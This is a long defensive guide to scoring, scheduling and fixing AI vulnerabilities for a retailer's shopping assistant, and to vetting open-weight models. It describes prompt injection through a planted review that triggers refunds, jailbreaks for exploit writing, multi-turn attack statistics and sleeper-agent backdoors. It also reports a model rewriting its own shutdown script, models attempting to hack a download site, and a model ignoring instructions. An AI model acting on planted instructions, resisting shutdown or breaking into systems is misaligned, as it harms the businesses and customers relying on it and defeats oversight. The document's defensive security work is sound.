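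*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who look for them in good faith, and a centre that passes each report to every affected company. The centre is the most useful of these for jailbreaks, because a prompt that works on one company's model often works on others, and those models stay exposed if the reporter tells only one company.

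Anthropic has taken a narrower step by opening a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, for jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 that could help with cyberattacks. A retailer that finds a planted review has no comparable place to report it. The retailer should at least tell the model provider and the platform operator, and keep the exact text so they can reproduce the attack.

### CVSS: how severe a vulnerability is

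CVSS scores combine how easily an attacker can exploit a vulnerability with the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. Version 4.0 uses a lookup table, but version 3.1 has a formula that is easy to work through by hand. If the damage stays within the vulnerable component, it is:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

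The score is the sum of the two, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. If the impact is zero, so is the score. C, I and A stand for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for some and 0.56 for severe. The other four numbers are highest when the attacker can work over the internet (AV = 0.85), the attack is simple (AC = 0.77), the attacker needs no account (PR = 0.85) and no victim has to do anything (UI = 0.85).

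The serving bug gets the worst value on every exploitability and impact metric. Its impact subscore is 5.87 and its exploitability subscore is 3.89, which gives a score of 9.8, in the critical range of CVSS.

For prompt injection, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) assumes severe damage to integrity and none to confidentiality or availability, which gives an impact of 3.60 and a score of 7.5, or high. The retailer's engineers could fairly disagree. If they decide that the planted review takes effect only after a customer asks a question, UI drops to 0.62 and the score to 6.5. If they keep the original UI but rate the integrity damage as partial, because the attacker controls only refunds, the score is 5.3. Both scores are medium. The paper also gives 7.5 to badly separated user sessions and to errors in the software that coordinates a model's tasks, so nobody can rank the three by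 score.

The jailbreak scores zero because it reads no private data, alters no records and leaves the service running, so the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts (C, I and A) are all 0. The score would be the same if the model had explained how to attack a hospital, because CVSS measures damage to computer systems rather than the harm someone does with an answer.

### EPSS: how likely an attack is

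The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), EPSS draws on more than 1,400 features, and its third version can match the risk coverage of a CVSS-based strategy with an eighth of the repair work. The estimate covers the whole internet, so it ignores whether a particular server matters to its owner.

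EPSS helps to show how much risk a deadline allows. Suppose it gives the serving bug a 30% chance of exploitation within 30 days. If that chance applies to the retailer and the daily risk is constant, the chance of an attack is 3.5% within three days, 15% within 14 days and 51% within 60 days. Real attacks tend to bunch soon after disclosure, so the risk in the first few days is probably higher.

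The planted instruction and the jailbreak have no CVE numbers, so they have no EPSS scores. A company that sorted its repairs by EPSS would put both at the bottom, even if attackers were using them every day.

### SSVC: what to do next

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a decision tree instead of a score. In the version from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the decision depends on whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether an attacker can automate the attack, whether it gives partial or total control of the system, and how badly it would affect the organisation's work and the public. The four possible decisions are Track and Track with closer monitoring, which both allow repair on the normal timetable; Attend, which means repair sooner than normal; and Act, which means repair as soon as possible.

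Suppose a researcher has published working attack code for the serving bug, but nobody has used it yet. Fraudsters are already planting reviews, and people are sharing the jailbreak online. The retailer answers "medium" to the question about its work and the public.

| | Serving bug | Planted instruction | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | 9.8 | 7.5, or as low as 5.3 | 0 |
| EPSS (assumed) | 30% | No score | No score |
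| SSVC | Track, with closer monitoring | Attend | Attend, with a forced answer about control |

SSVC ranks the planted instruction above the serving bug because someone is already exploiting the instruction and can easily automate posting reviews. The serving bug's decision changes to Act as soon as attackers start using it. The jailbreak's result is less reliable because the tree's only options are partial or total control of a system. A jailbreak gives neither, so "partial" is the closest answer.

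On this evidence, I would not use any one of the three alone to set the order of repairs. CVSS is useful for describing a software bug to others, EPSS for sorting thousands of bugs with CVE numbers, and SSVC for deciding what to do about the few that remain.

### Scores made for jailbreaks and agents

A dispute in June 2026 showed why AI companies want a common scale. According to Resilient Cyber, Amazon researchers reportedly used a jailbreak to get Claude Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access worldwide because it couldn't check users' nationalities. Anthropic then found that weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same things, so the jailbreak seems to have given attackers little they couldn't already get.

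Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, as IT Brief New Zealand reports. It has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to use
- how easily people can find out about it

On this scale, a widely known jailbreak that works on the first try could still rank low if a weaker model gives the same help. That is the right result for a government deciding whether to restrict a model. However, Anthropic has an interest in low ratings for its own models, so somebody else should do the scoring. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a similar proposal made in November by the Frontier Model Forum, which raises the same problem because the Forum is an industry body.

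Resilient Cyber points out that these measures ignore how the model is deployed. A jailbroken shopping assistant is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that can change a company's live systems. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and focuses first on agents. It suits the planted instruction better than the jailbreak scales, which don't really cover it. Resilient Cyber is written by a founding member of the project, who favours it, but the argument about deployment is valid regardless of that connection.

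### Deadlines in force in late 2026

The strictest general rule is CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive issued on 10 June that binds US federal civilian agencies. It sets deadlines based on four yes-or-no questions: whether the vulnerable system is publicly exposed, whether the vulnerability is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV), whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and whether exploiting it gives the attacker total control. CISA publishes the last three answers for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether its system is exposed.

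Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) describes the resulting deadlines:

| Deadline | Typical case |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | Known exploitation and total control |
| 3 days | No known exploitation yet, but exposed, automatable and giving total control |
| 14 days | Most other known exploited vulnerabilities |
| 60 days | Lower-risk cases, such as an automatable exploit that gives partial control of an internal system |
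| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors |

Under the directive, an agency running the retailer's serving software would have three days to fix the bug, while SSVC as applied above gave the bug an ordinary timetable. The directive gives much more weight to public exposure than SSVC does. It sets no deadline for the planted instruction or the jailbreak, because CISA's answers are attached to CVE numbers, which neither of them has.

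Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026. The directive replaced two older ones. BOD 19-02 allowed 15 days for critical vulnerabilities on internet-facing systems and 30 days for high-severity ones. BOD 22-01 allowed two weeks for most known exploited vulnerabilities and six months for those with CVE numbers from before 2021.

The check for intruders matters because a patch doesn't remove someone already inside. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA recommends that a team define the scope within two hours of the vulnerability entering the catalogue, then save the contents of memory before patching, since switching a machine off erases them. The team should analyse that evidence on the second day and report by the end of the third.

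Cloud services that sell to the US government follow FedRAMP, the federal programme that certifies them. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets time limits by certification class, and the clock starts when the provider evaluates the vulnerability. These are the limits for Class C, the second strictest:

| Potential harm to agencies | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
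|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| 2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The shortest time limit in Class D is 12 hours. Providers must adopt the rules from 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification of services that don't follow them. But FedRAMP words the time limits as "should", not "must", and a provider can meet them by reducing the risk to a lower level without removing the vulnerability. For known exploited vulnerabilities, FedRAMP expects providers to remove them by the date CISA sets, even if they have already blocked the attack.

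FedRAMP's rules suit AI better than the federal directive does because they cover weaknesses without CVE numbers. These would include an assistant's tendency to obey instructions planted in reviews. FedRAMP (2026) also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't, and calls the old monthly scans insufficient. Under that older system, providers had 30 days to fix high risks, 90 days for moderate risks and 180 days for low risks.

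PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, is the rule most likely to apply directly to a furniture retailer. Version 4.0.1, published in 2024, gives businesses one month from a patch's release to install it if it fixes a critical vulnerability on a system that handles card data or could affect its security. Version 4.0 had briefly applied the same limit to high-severity patches. If the assistant's server is connected to the payment system, the serving bug falls under this rule. A month is a long time for a bug with public attack code, so compliance doesn't prove that the retailer acted quickly enough.

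### The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting clock

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting to the authorities, which are different from deadlines for repair. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, since 11 September 2026 manufacturers of digital products have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due at most 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, with the final report due within a month.

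If the maker of the serving software learns of an attack at nine on a Monday morning, it must send the warning by nine on Tuesday and the notification by nine on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If a patch is ready on 20 October, the report is due by 3 November, but if the patch takes until January, the report can wait too. Elsewhere the Act requires repairs "without delay" but gives no number of days.

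ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) says the reporting duty also covers organisations that look after open-source software, to the extent that they help develop such products. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that a customer complaint or a news story may be enough to make a manufacturer aware and start the reporting deadline, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product.

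The retailer probably only uses the serving software, so it has no such report to file unless it also distributes its own product, such as a shopping app. It benefits indirectly, because makers now have a reason to find out quickly whether attackers are exploiting bugs in their products.

### What it means to fix a model

Vulnerabilities in models can seldom be fixed as completely as ordinary software bugs, which a patch removes by replacing the faulty code. Remediation can mean either removing a vulnerability or reducing its risk to an accepted level. FedRAMP uses the word only for complete removal and calls everything else mitigation. Under FedRAMP's definition, nobody can remediate jailbreaks as a class. Resilient Cyber describes a 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

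There are still several ways to reduce the risk in a hosted model. The times in this table are rough.

| Fix | Speed | How complete it is | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, by the retailer or provider | Hours to weeks | Stops known attacks and close variants | Reworded attacks, and ordinary requests to count wrongful blocks |
| System prompt, by the retailer | Minutes to hours | Weak, because the model may ignore it | The attack, and a sample of every task the assistant does |
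| Withdrawn feature, by the retailer | Minutes to hours | Complete for harm that needs the feature | Whether any other route still reaches the feature, and whether the fallback works |
| Fine-tuning, usually by the provider | Days to weeks | Makes the behaviour rarer across many wordings | All safety and quality tests, since other behaviour may change |
| Retraining, by the provider | Months | Can remove a cause in the training data, but not every future attack | Everything, as for a new model |

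The best first response to the planted review is to remove the assistant's permission to issue refunds. The assistant may still try to follow the hidden instruction, but it won't be able to pay anyone. It is also worth changing the system prompt to say that reviews are not instructions, though that shouldn't be the only defence.

In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic trained a new classifier after the Amazon report. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation confirmed the result. Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June, 18 days after the export controls. At a 99% block rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure of over 99% also covers only the technique that the researchers reported.

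Filters also hinder honest users. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters to block some requests that were probably harmless. When Resilient Cyber's author used the model to look up research on jailbreaks, a filter switched the conversation to an older model.

Testing a fix takes many attempts. If the retailer tries 50 versions of the planted instruction and none works, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 failed attempts in a row, and the attempts would have to resemble what real attackers write. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to verify that model providers retest repaired models, including under attack where that applies, and that they try repairs in a staging environment (a private copy of the service) with a way to roll back.

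The provider of a hosted model can fix a vulnerability without the retailer doing anything, but the update can also change how the assistant handles returns. Pinning the model's version prevents unexpected changes but keeps the old vulnerability. The sensible compromise is to stay on the pinned version only while testing the new one, and to set a deadline for that testing. Copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded are harder to fix because the provider can't update them.

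### A schedule for the retailer

The retailer's schedule should set separate deadlines for containing the danger and for the lasting fix, because a provider may need months to improve a model, while the retailer can remove a permission the same day.

| Level | When it applies | Contain within | Fix within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Someone is exploiting it, or an outsider could automate an attack that takes over an exposed system | 4 hours | 3 days |
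| High | An outsider could steal data or money, but nobody is known to have tried | 2 days | 14 days |
| Moderate | The harm is small and reversible, or the attacker needs a staff account | 7 days | 60 days |
| Low | None of these | No limit | Next scheduled upgrade |

Both deadlines run from when anyone at the company learns of the problem, even if an engineer ranks it later. If a repair will miss its deadline, a named manager has to approve the delay, record what is protecting customers in the meantime and set a new date. Staff re-rank a vulnerability whenever the facts change, such as when attack code appears.

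The serving bug is urgent because it is exposed and automatable, and it gives an attacker total control. In the earlier example, a bug like this stayed open for 60 days after somebody published it on 2 March. Under the new schedule, the retailer subscribes to the software maker's security notices. It reads the notice on the morning of 2 March and blocks outside access to the serving software by the afternoon. It patches one of its three servers on 3 March and the other two on 4 March.

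The planted review is also urgent, because fraudsters are using it. Staff take over refunds within four hours. Within three days, engineers stop passing reviews to any part of the assistant that can approve payments, and they restore the feature only after the 300 test attacks. The retailer reports the weakness to the model provider, but its own deadline doesn't depend on the reply.

The jailbreak's severity level depends on what it makes the assistant do. If the assistant writes rude poems, the level is moderate, and adding a filter within 60 days is enough. If the assistant reveals other customers' addresses, the underlying weakness is its access to those addresses, and the retailer should remove that access at once.

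### How AI has changed the race to patch

Attackers can compare the code before and after a patch to see what the maker fixed, then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI can do much of that comparison quickly. CISA gives this as a reason for its three-day deadline, saying that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

The time attackers took to exploit vulnerabilities was already falling before AI models were much good at writing exploits. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at five days for 2023. AI can't explain most of that fall. It could well explain further falls since then, especially as the Fable 5 dispute showed that even fairly weak models can write some exploits, but how much it has contributed is uncertain.

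Jerry Gamblin of Cisco counted an average of 174 new CVEs a day in the early months of 2026, up from 132 in 2025, and forecast about 70,000 for the year, a rise of 46% (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). AI probably accounts for some of the increase, but more people are also looking for bugs and more organisations can assign CVE numbers.

The CVE Program is running a pilot in which researchers at leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to the bugs they find. Its criteria exclude bugs with no practical security relevance, which should reduce the number of irrelevant entries. Participants at a July forum on AI-enabled bug discovery reached no clear consensus on broader changes, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026).

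Organisations are falling behind in fixing vulnerabilities. Tenable cites Verizon's finding that they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to fully fix one rose to 43 days. Tenable sells tools for managing vulnerabilities, so it has a reason to emphasise these numbers, but CISA also relied on them.

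### The danger of patching in a hurry

Patches can also break things. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the US director of national intelligence had attributed a November outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software caused a larger outage, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. That update contained new detection rules and wasn't a patch for a vulnerability. It did its damage because it reached almost every customer at once, which can also happen with patches.

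The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls CISA's deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It objects that a three-day deadline only works if a patch exists, and worries that people will mistake a rule for federal agencies for a standard that every company should meet. The objection about missing patches is weaker than it looks, because an agency can also comply by disabling the vulnerable system or taking it off the internet, according to *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026). Either step may be disruptive, but is possible within three days.

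The case for short deadlines is that attackers now move in days or hours, and teams given 30 days tend to take all 30. Supporters of risk-based deadlines argue that nobody can fix everything in three days, and that a team that tries will spend its time on bugs no attacker would bother with. CISA accepts both arguments in its directive. When it tried the new rules on one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. One agency may not be typical, but if the proportions are roughly similar elsewhere, the three-day deadline is much less burdensome than it sounds.

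Deferring fixes carries its own risk because attackers can combine several minor bugs into a serious attack, and AI may make that easier. A company that defers 60% of its vulnerabilities therefore has to keep checking whether any of them has become more dangerous.

The retailer can compare the risk of an untested patch with the risk of waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $20,000, and three days of testing would cut that chance to 0.5%, saving $300 on average. If a break-in would cost $500,000 and the serving bug has a 3.5% chance of exploitation in those three days, waiting costs $17,500 on average, so the retailer should patch immediately. For a bug with a 0.1% chance of exploitation over 30 days, waiting three days costs only about $50 on average, so testing first is better. In either case, patching one server and watching it for an hour before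 patching the others removes much of the outage risk.

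## Assessing an open-weight model before using it

Before the furniture retailer can use its repair schedule, it has to choose a model to run itself. An open-weight model usually comes as a download, with no contract and no support if something goes wrong. The retailer has to decide whether the model is safe enough for its own customers, which is a separate question from whether the developer should have published the weights.

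A downloaded model can cause problems in four ways, and passing a check for one provides almost no evidence about the others. For example, a file with no malicious code can still contain a model that accepts whatever it reads in a product review as true.

| Source of risk | Main check | What the check can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The file | Accept only a safe format, and load it first on an isolated machine | Whether the model gives safe answers |
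| The supply chain | Compare hashes, verify signatures, trace the model's ancestry | Whether the developer trained it carefully or honestly |
| The model's behaviour | Attack the exact copy the retailer will run | That the model has no hidden trigger |
| Upkeep | Find out who announces and fixes flaws | Whether they will still do so next year |

### Files that run code when they load

Serving software has to load a model's numbers from a stored file before it can run the model. Many older models use pickle, a Python file format that can store almost any kind of object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and those instructions can call functions on the computer that opens the file. A malicious file can therefore run a program as soon as an engineer loads it. If the server where the file is loaded holds the password to the order database, the attacker may get that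 password.

The safetensors format avoids this because it has no way to express an instruction. The file starts with a short header that lists each table's name, number type, dimensions and position, and the rest of the file is numbers. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The retailer often gives up nothing by choosing this format. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai offers one of the strongest open models in safetensors on its *GLM-5.3* page at Hugging Face, a large download site for models.

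The download includes more than the weights. Some models come with Python code that defines an unusual design, and the loading software will run that code if the engineer turns on a setting that allows it. The retailer should leave that setting off unless somebody has read the code. Most chat models also come with a template, a short script that arranges the system prompt and the customer's messages into the text the model receives. Anyone who alters the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. A bug in the serving software could also let a malformed file do damage, whatever its format.

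Scanners search pickle files for calls to dangerous functions. They work best on tricks their developers already know, so a clean scan is only weak evidence that a file is safe. If a model exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it to safetensors on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords, then wipe the machine.

### Hashes, signatures and repackaged models

A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whatever the file's size. Changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different hash. The retailer calculates the hash of its download and compares it with the one the developer published.

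A matching hash shows that the file arrived intact. It shows little more if the hash and the file came from the same site, because an intruder who replaced one could replace the other. Attackers do target download sites. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions that OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and that the site fended them off with some effort.

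A digital signature is better. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder at the download site can't forge a valid signature for a replacement file as long as the secret key stays secret and the signature method is sound. The retailer still has to get the public key from a source it trusts.

Neither check proves that the model behaves well. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the poisoned model, and the signature will be valid.

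Converting a model to another format changes the file, so the original's hash no longer matches and a signature on the original doesn't cover the new file. Unsloth AI's *GLM-5.3-GGUF*, for example, is a conversion of Z.ai's model that includes heavily compressed versions needing less memory. Nothing suggests that it is unsafe, but a retailer that installs it is trusting Unsloth AI as well as Z.ai.

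Compression stores each weight less precisely, which can change the model's answers. When NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a compressed version of an earlier Z.ai model, it first reproduced the developer's results on two benchmarks to rule out faults in its own setup and check that compression hadn't noticeably hurt performance (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The retailer should do the same and add safety tests, since compression might leave maths scores unchanged but make the model easier to fool.

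A model's name may also not reveal its origin. A joint report by the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China warns that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into products that never disclose the original. The committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models, and were briefed by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They want an American alternative, which gives them a reason to stress the dangers, but the warning about renamed copies applies to models from any country. If the retailer picks a "customer service" model that a small company fine-tuned, it needs to know what the original model was, or it won't realise that a flaw reported in the original affects its own assistant.

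### Jailbreak tests and *Death by a Thousand Prompts*

Test results for a developer's hosted service may not apply to the downloaded model, because the download doesn't include the developer's filters. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. A retailer that had read only the 12% figure would badly underestimate the risk of running its own copy.

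*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open-weight models. In the single-turn test, each model received 1,024 malicious prompts with no follow-up. In the multi-turn test, another model conversed with each tested model, typically for five to ten turns, and adjusted its approach to the answers. It pursued 96 malicious goals using five strategies, such as starting with harmless requests and then escalating. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

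| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Meta Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| Zhipu AI GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Google Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

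On average, 13% of single-prompt attacks and 64% of conversational attacks succeeded. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. The comparison slightly favors conversational attacks, because an attacker who can react to each refusal gets several tries. Testing with conversations is still more realistic for a shop whose customers hold conversations with the model, and it can change the choice of model. Qwen looks slightly safer than Gemma when tested with single prompts, but in conversation attackers succeeded against Qwen more than three times as often as against Gemma.

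Several limitations make the table unreliable as a ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both wrote the multi-turn attacks and judged whether they worked, and Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and negatives. They credit Gemma's low multi-turn figure to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma is also by far the smallest of the eight models, and some of its "safe" answers may come from a model too weak to do what the attacker wanted. The paper gives a total of 499 conversations across all models, but this is probably the number for each model, because testing each of 96 goals with five strategies already takes 480. The test included no closed models, so it can't show that open models are easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

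Cisco has a commercial interest too. It ran the tests with its own product, AI Validation, and the paper recommends that companies consider buying "advanced AI security solutions". The numbers may still be right, and the general finding that attacks succeed more often when the attacker persists is plausible. But I see this interest as a reason for the retailer to run its own multi-turn tests, especially as newer models have replaced most of the ones Cisco tested.

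### Agent hijacking and the US government's tests

A customer who gets the assistant to write something offensive embarrasses the retailer, while a planted review can cost the retailer money. CAISI uses the term "agent hijacking" for attacks like the planted review.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

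The jailbreak figures are more useful to an adopter than the ratio, because "twelve times as likely" could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. A company might accept the first but probably not the second.

By July 2026, CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, much as the retailer would. The model worked as an agent in a simulated office, and testers hid instructions in an email, calendar event or document to try to make it carry out one of four malicious tasks. For each combination, they chose the most successful of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios, then measured its success rate on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

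CAISI then had an automated system keep generating new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This evidence is weaker because it covers only one malicious task and one hiding place. The American models also ran with their developers' filters on, while the open models had no filters. The test fairly compares what a customer gets by default, but it doesn't separate the effect of the models from that of the filters. The retailer could narrow the gap by adding its own filters.

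GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the latest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) summarises CAISI's September assessment of what the model can do in a cyberattack. The July *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the same question for another Chinese model. These results bear mainly on the risk of releasing a model. A shop that wants to know how easily a review could hijack either model will have to test that itself.

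Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, though it published its concerns alongside the observation that the model can help defenders. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is probably the bigger concern for an adopter, because an assistant that ignores an instruction such as "never promise a refund" causes trouble without any attacker.

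No model on the market is likely to be immune to hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They hijacked every model at least once, though some far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models tended to work on the less resistant ones too, but the reverse wasn't true. A tester with limited time should therefore start with attacks that have worked on a resistant model.

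### Criticism of the government tests

The US government has not judged DeepSeek neutrally. When NIST published its evaluation of DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the evaluation failed to distinguish between three ways of using the model. Using DeepSeek's own app sends messages to servers in China, running the weights on one's own machine sends DeepSeek nothing, and using another company's hosted copy means relying on that company's privacy controls.

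Hartford is right about the data, and the retailer needs to make that distinction, but it doesn't address the security findings. Hijacking exploits a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it processes, and running the model on the retailer's own machines doesn't remove that tendency.

Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI* makes the opposite complaint, that American testing of Chinese models has been "slow and sporadic". Its author, a former State Department official, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 model within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Late results can be nearly useless to an adopter because a newer version of the model may already be out. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only 28 days after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2.

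### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date. The developer or anyone who poisoned the training data or fine-tuned a copy before passing it on could plant one. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

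Testing can find a backdoor by luck but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Checking all 125 trillion such sequences at a million per second would take about four years, and checking all five-word sequences at the same rate would take roughly ten billion years.

Statistical testing doesn't help much either. If the retailer runs 10,000 realistic conversations and sees nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar conversations would go wrong. That estimate applies to customers, who would type a trigger only by accident, but not to an attacker who knows the trigger and will type it on the first attempt.

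In a note accompanying *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford points out that the 2025 evaluation contains no evidence of backdoors or malicious code. The House committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Both can be true, and neither gives the retailer reason to think a particular model has a backdoor. A hosted model could also have one, and the retailer couldn't examine its weights.

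The practical defence is to limit what a triggered model could do. The retailer can block the model's server from contacting the internet, let the assistant look up only the logged-in customer's orders, and give it no access to payments. A trigger could still produce a strange answer, but it couldn't take money or send the customer list to an outside server.

### Who looks after the model

If the retailer downloads a model instead of using a hosted one, it has no single supplier to complain to. The makers of the serving software announce bugs and publish patches, but flaws in the model's behaviour seldom get CVE numbers, so the retailer has to watch the developer's page, the discussion there and published research. It should give that job to a specific employee, with an hour a week to do it.

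The developer may respond to a flaw by improving its next model instead of fixing the current one. GLM-5.3 appeared 59 days after GLM-5.2. The old weights still work after a successor is released, so it is easy to keep using them long after anyone has stopped looking for their flaws. Unless the developer promises support until a certain date, the retailer should set its own retirement date.

Licence terms can also change between versions. DeepSeek releases its weights mainly under the permissive MIT licence, while GLM-5.3 has its own licence. The House committees found that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and they cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The retailer's downloaded copy would keep running, but the retailer might never get the improved version. The committees say replacing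 a model can take months, so the retailer should identify a second candidate before it needs one.

### What the retailer gains

Running its own copy takes all this work, but it lets the retailer keep control of its customers' messages, as long as the company that rents out the machines is trustworthy. The retailer also controls the model's version, so an unannounced update like the one to GPT-4o couldn't reach the assistant overnight.

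Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model, which is one of DeepSeek's arguments for publishing weights. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers and test it however it liked. But it assessed Kimi K3 before the weights were due out, and the way that model was hosted limited CAISI and its British partner to a selection of cyber tests. Even critics of Chinese models acknowledge that open models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and more customisation, as the chairmen do in their letter in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

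### The retailer's decision

Suppose the retailer has found a candidate in safetensors format. The signature is valid, the download includes no extra code, an engineer has read the template, and the licence allows commercial use. The retailer still needs to test the model's behaviour. Before doing so, it writes down a requirement that no single wording of a planted instruction may succeed more than 5% of the time.

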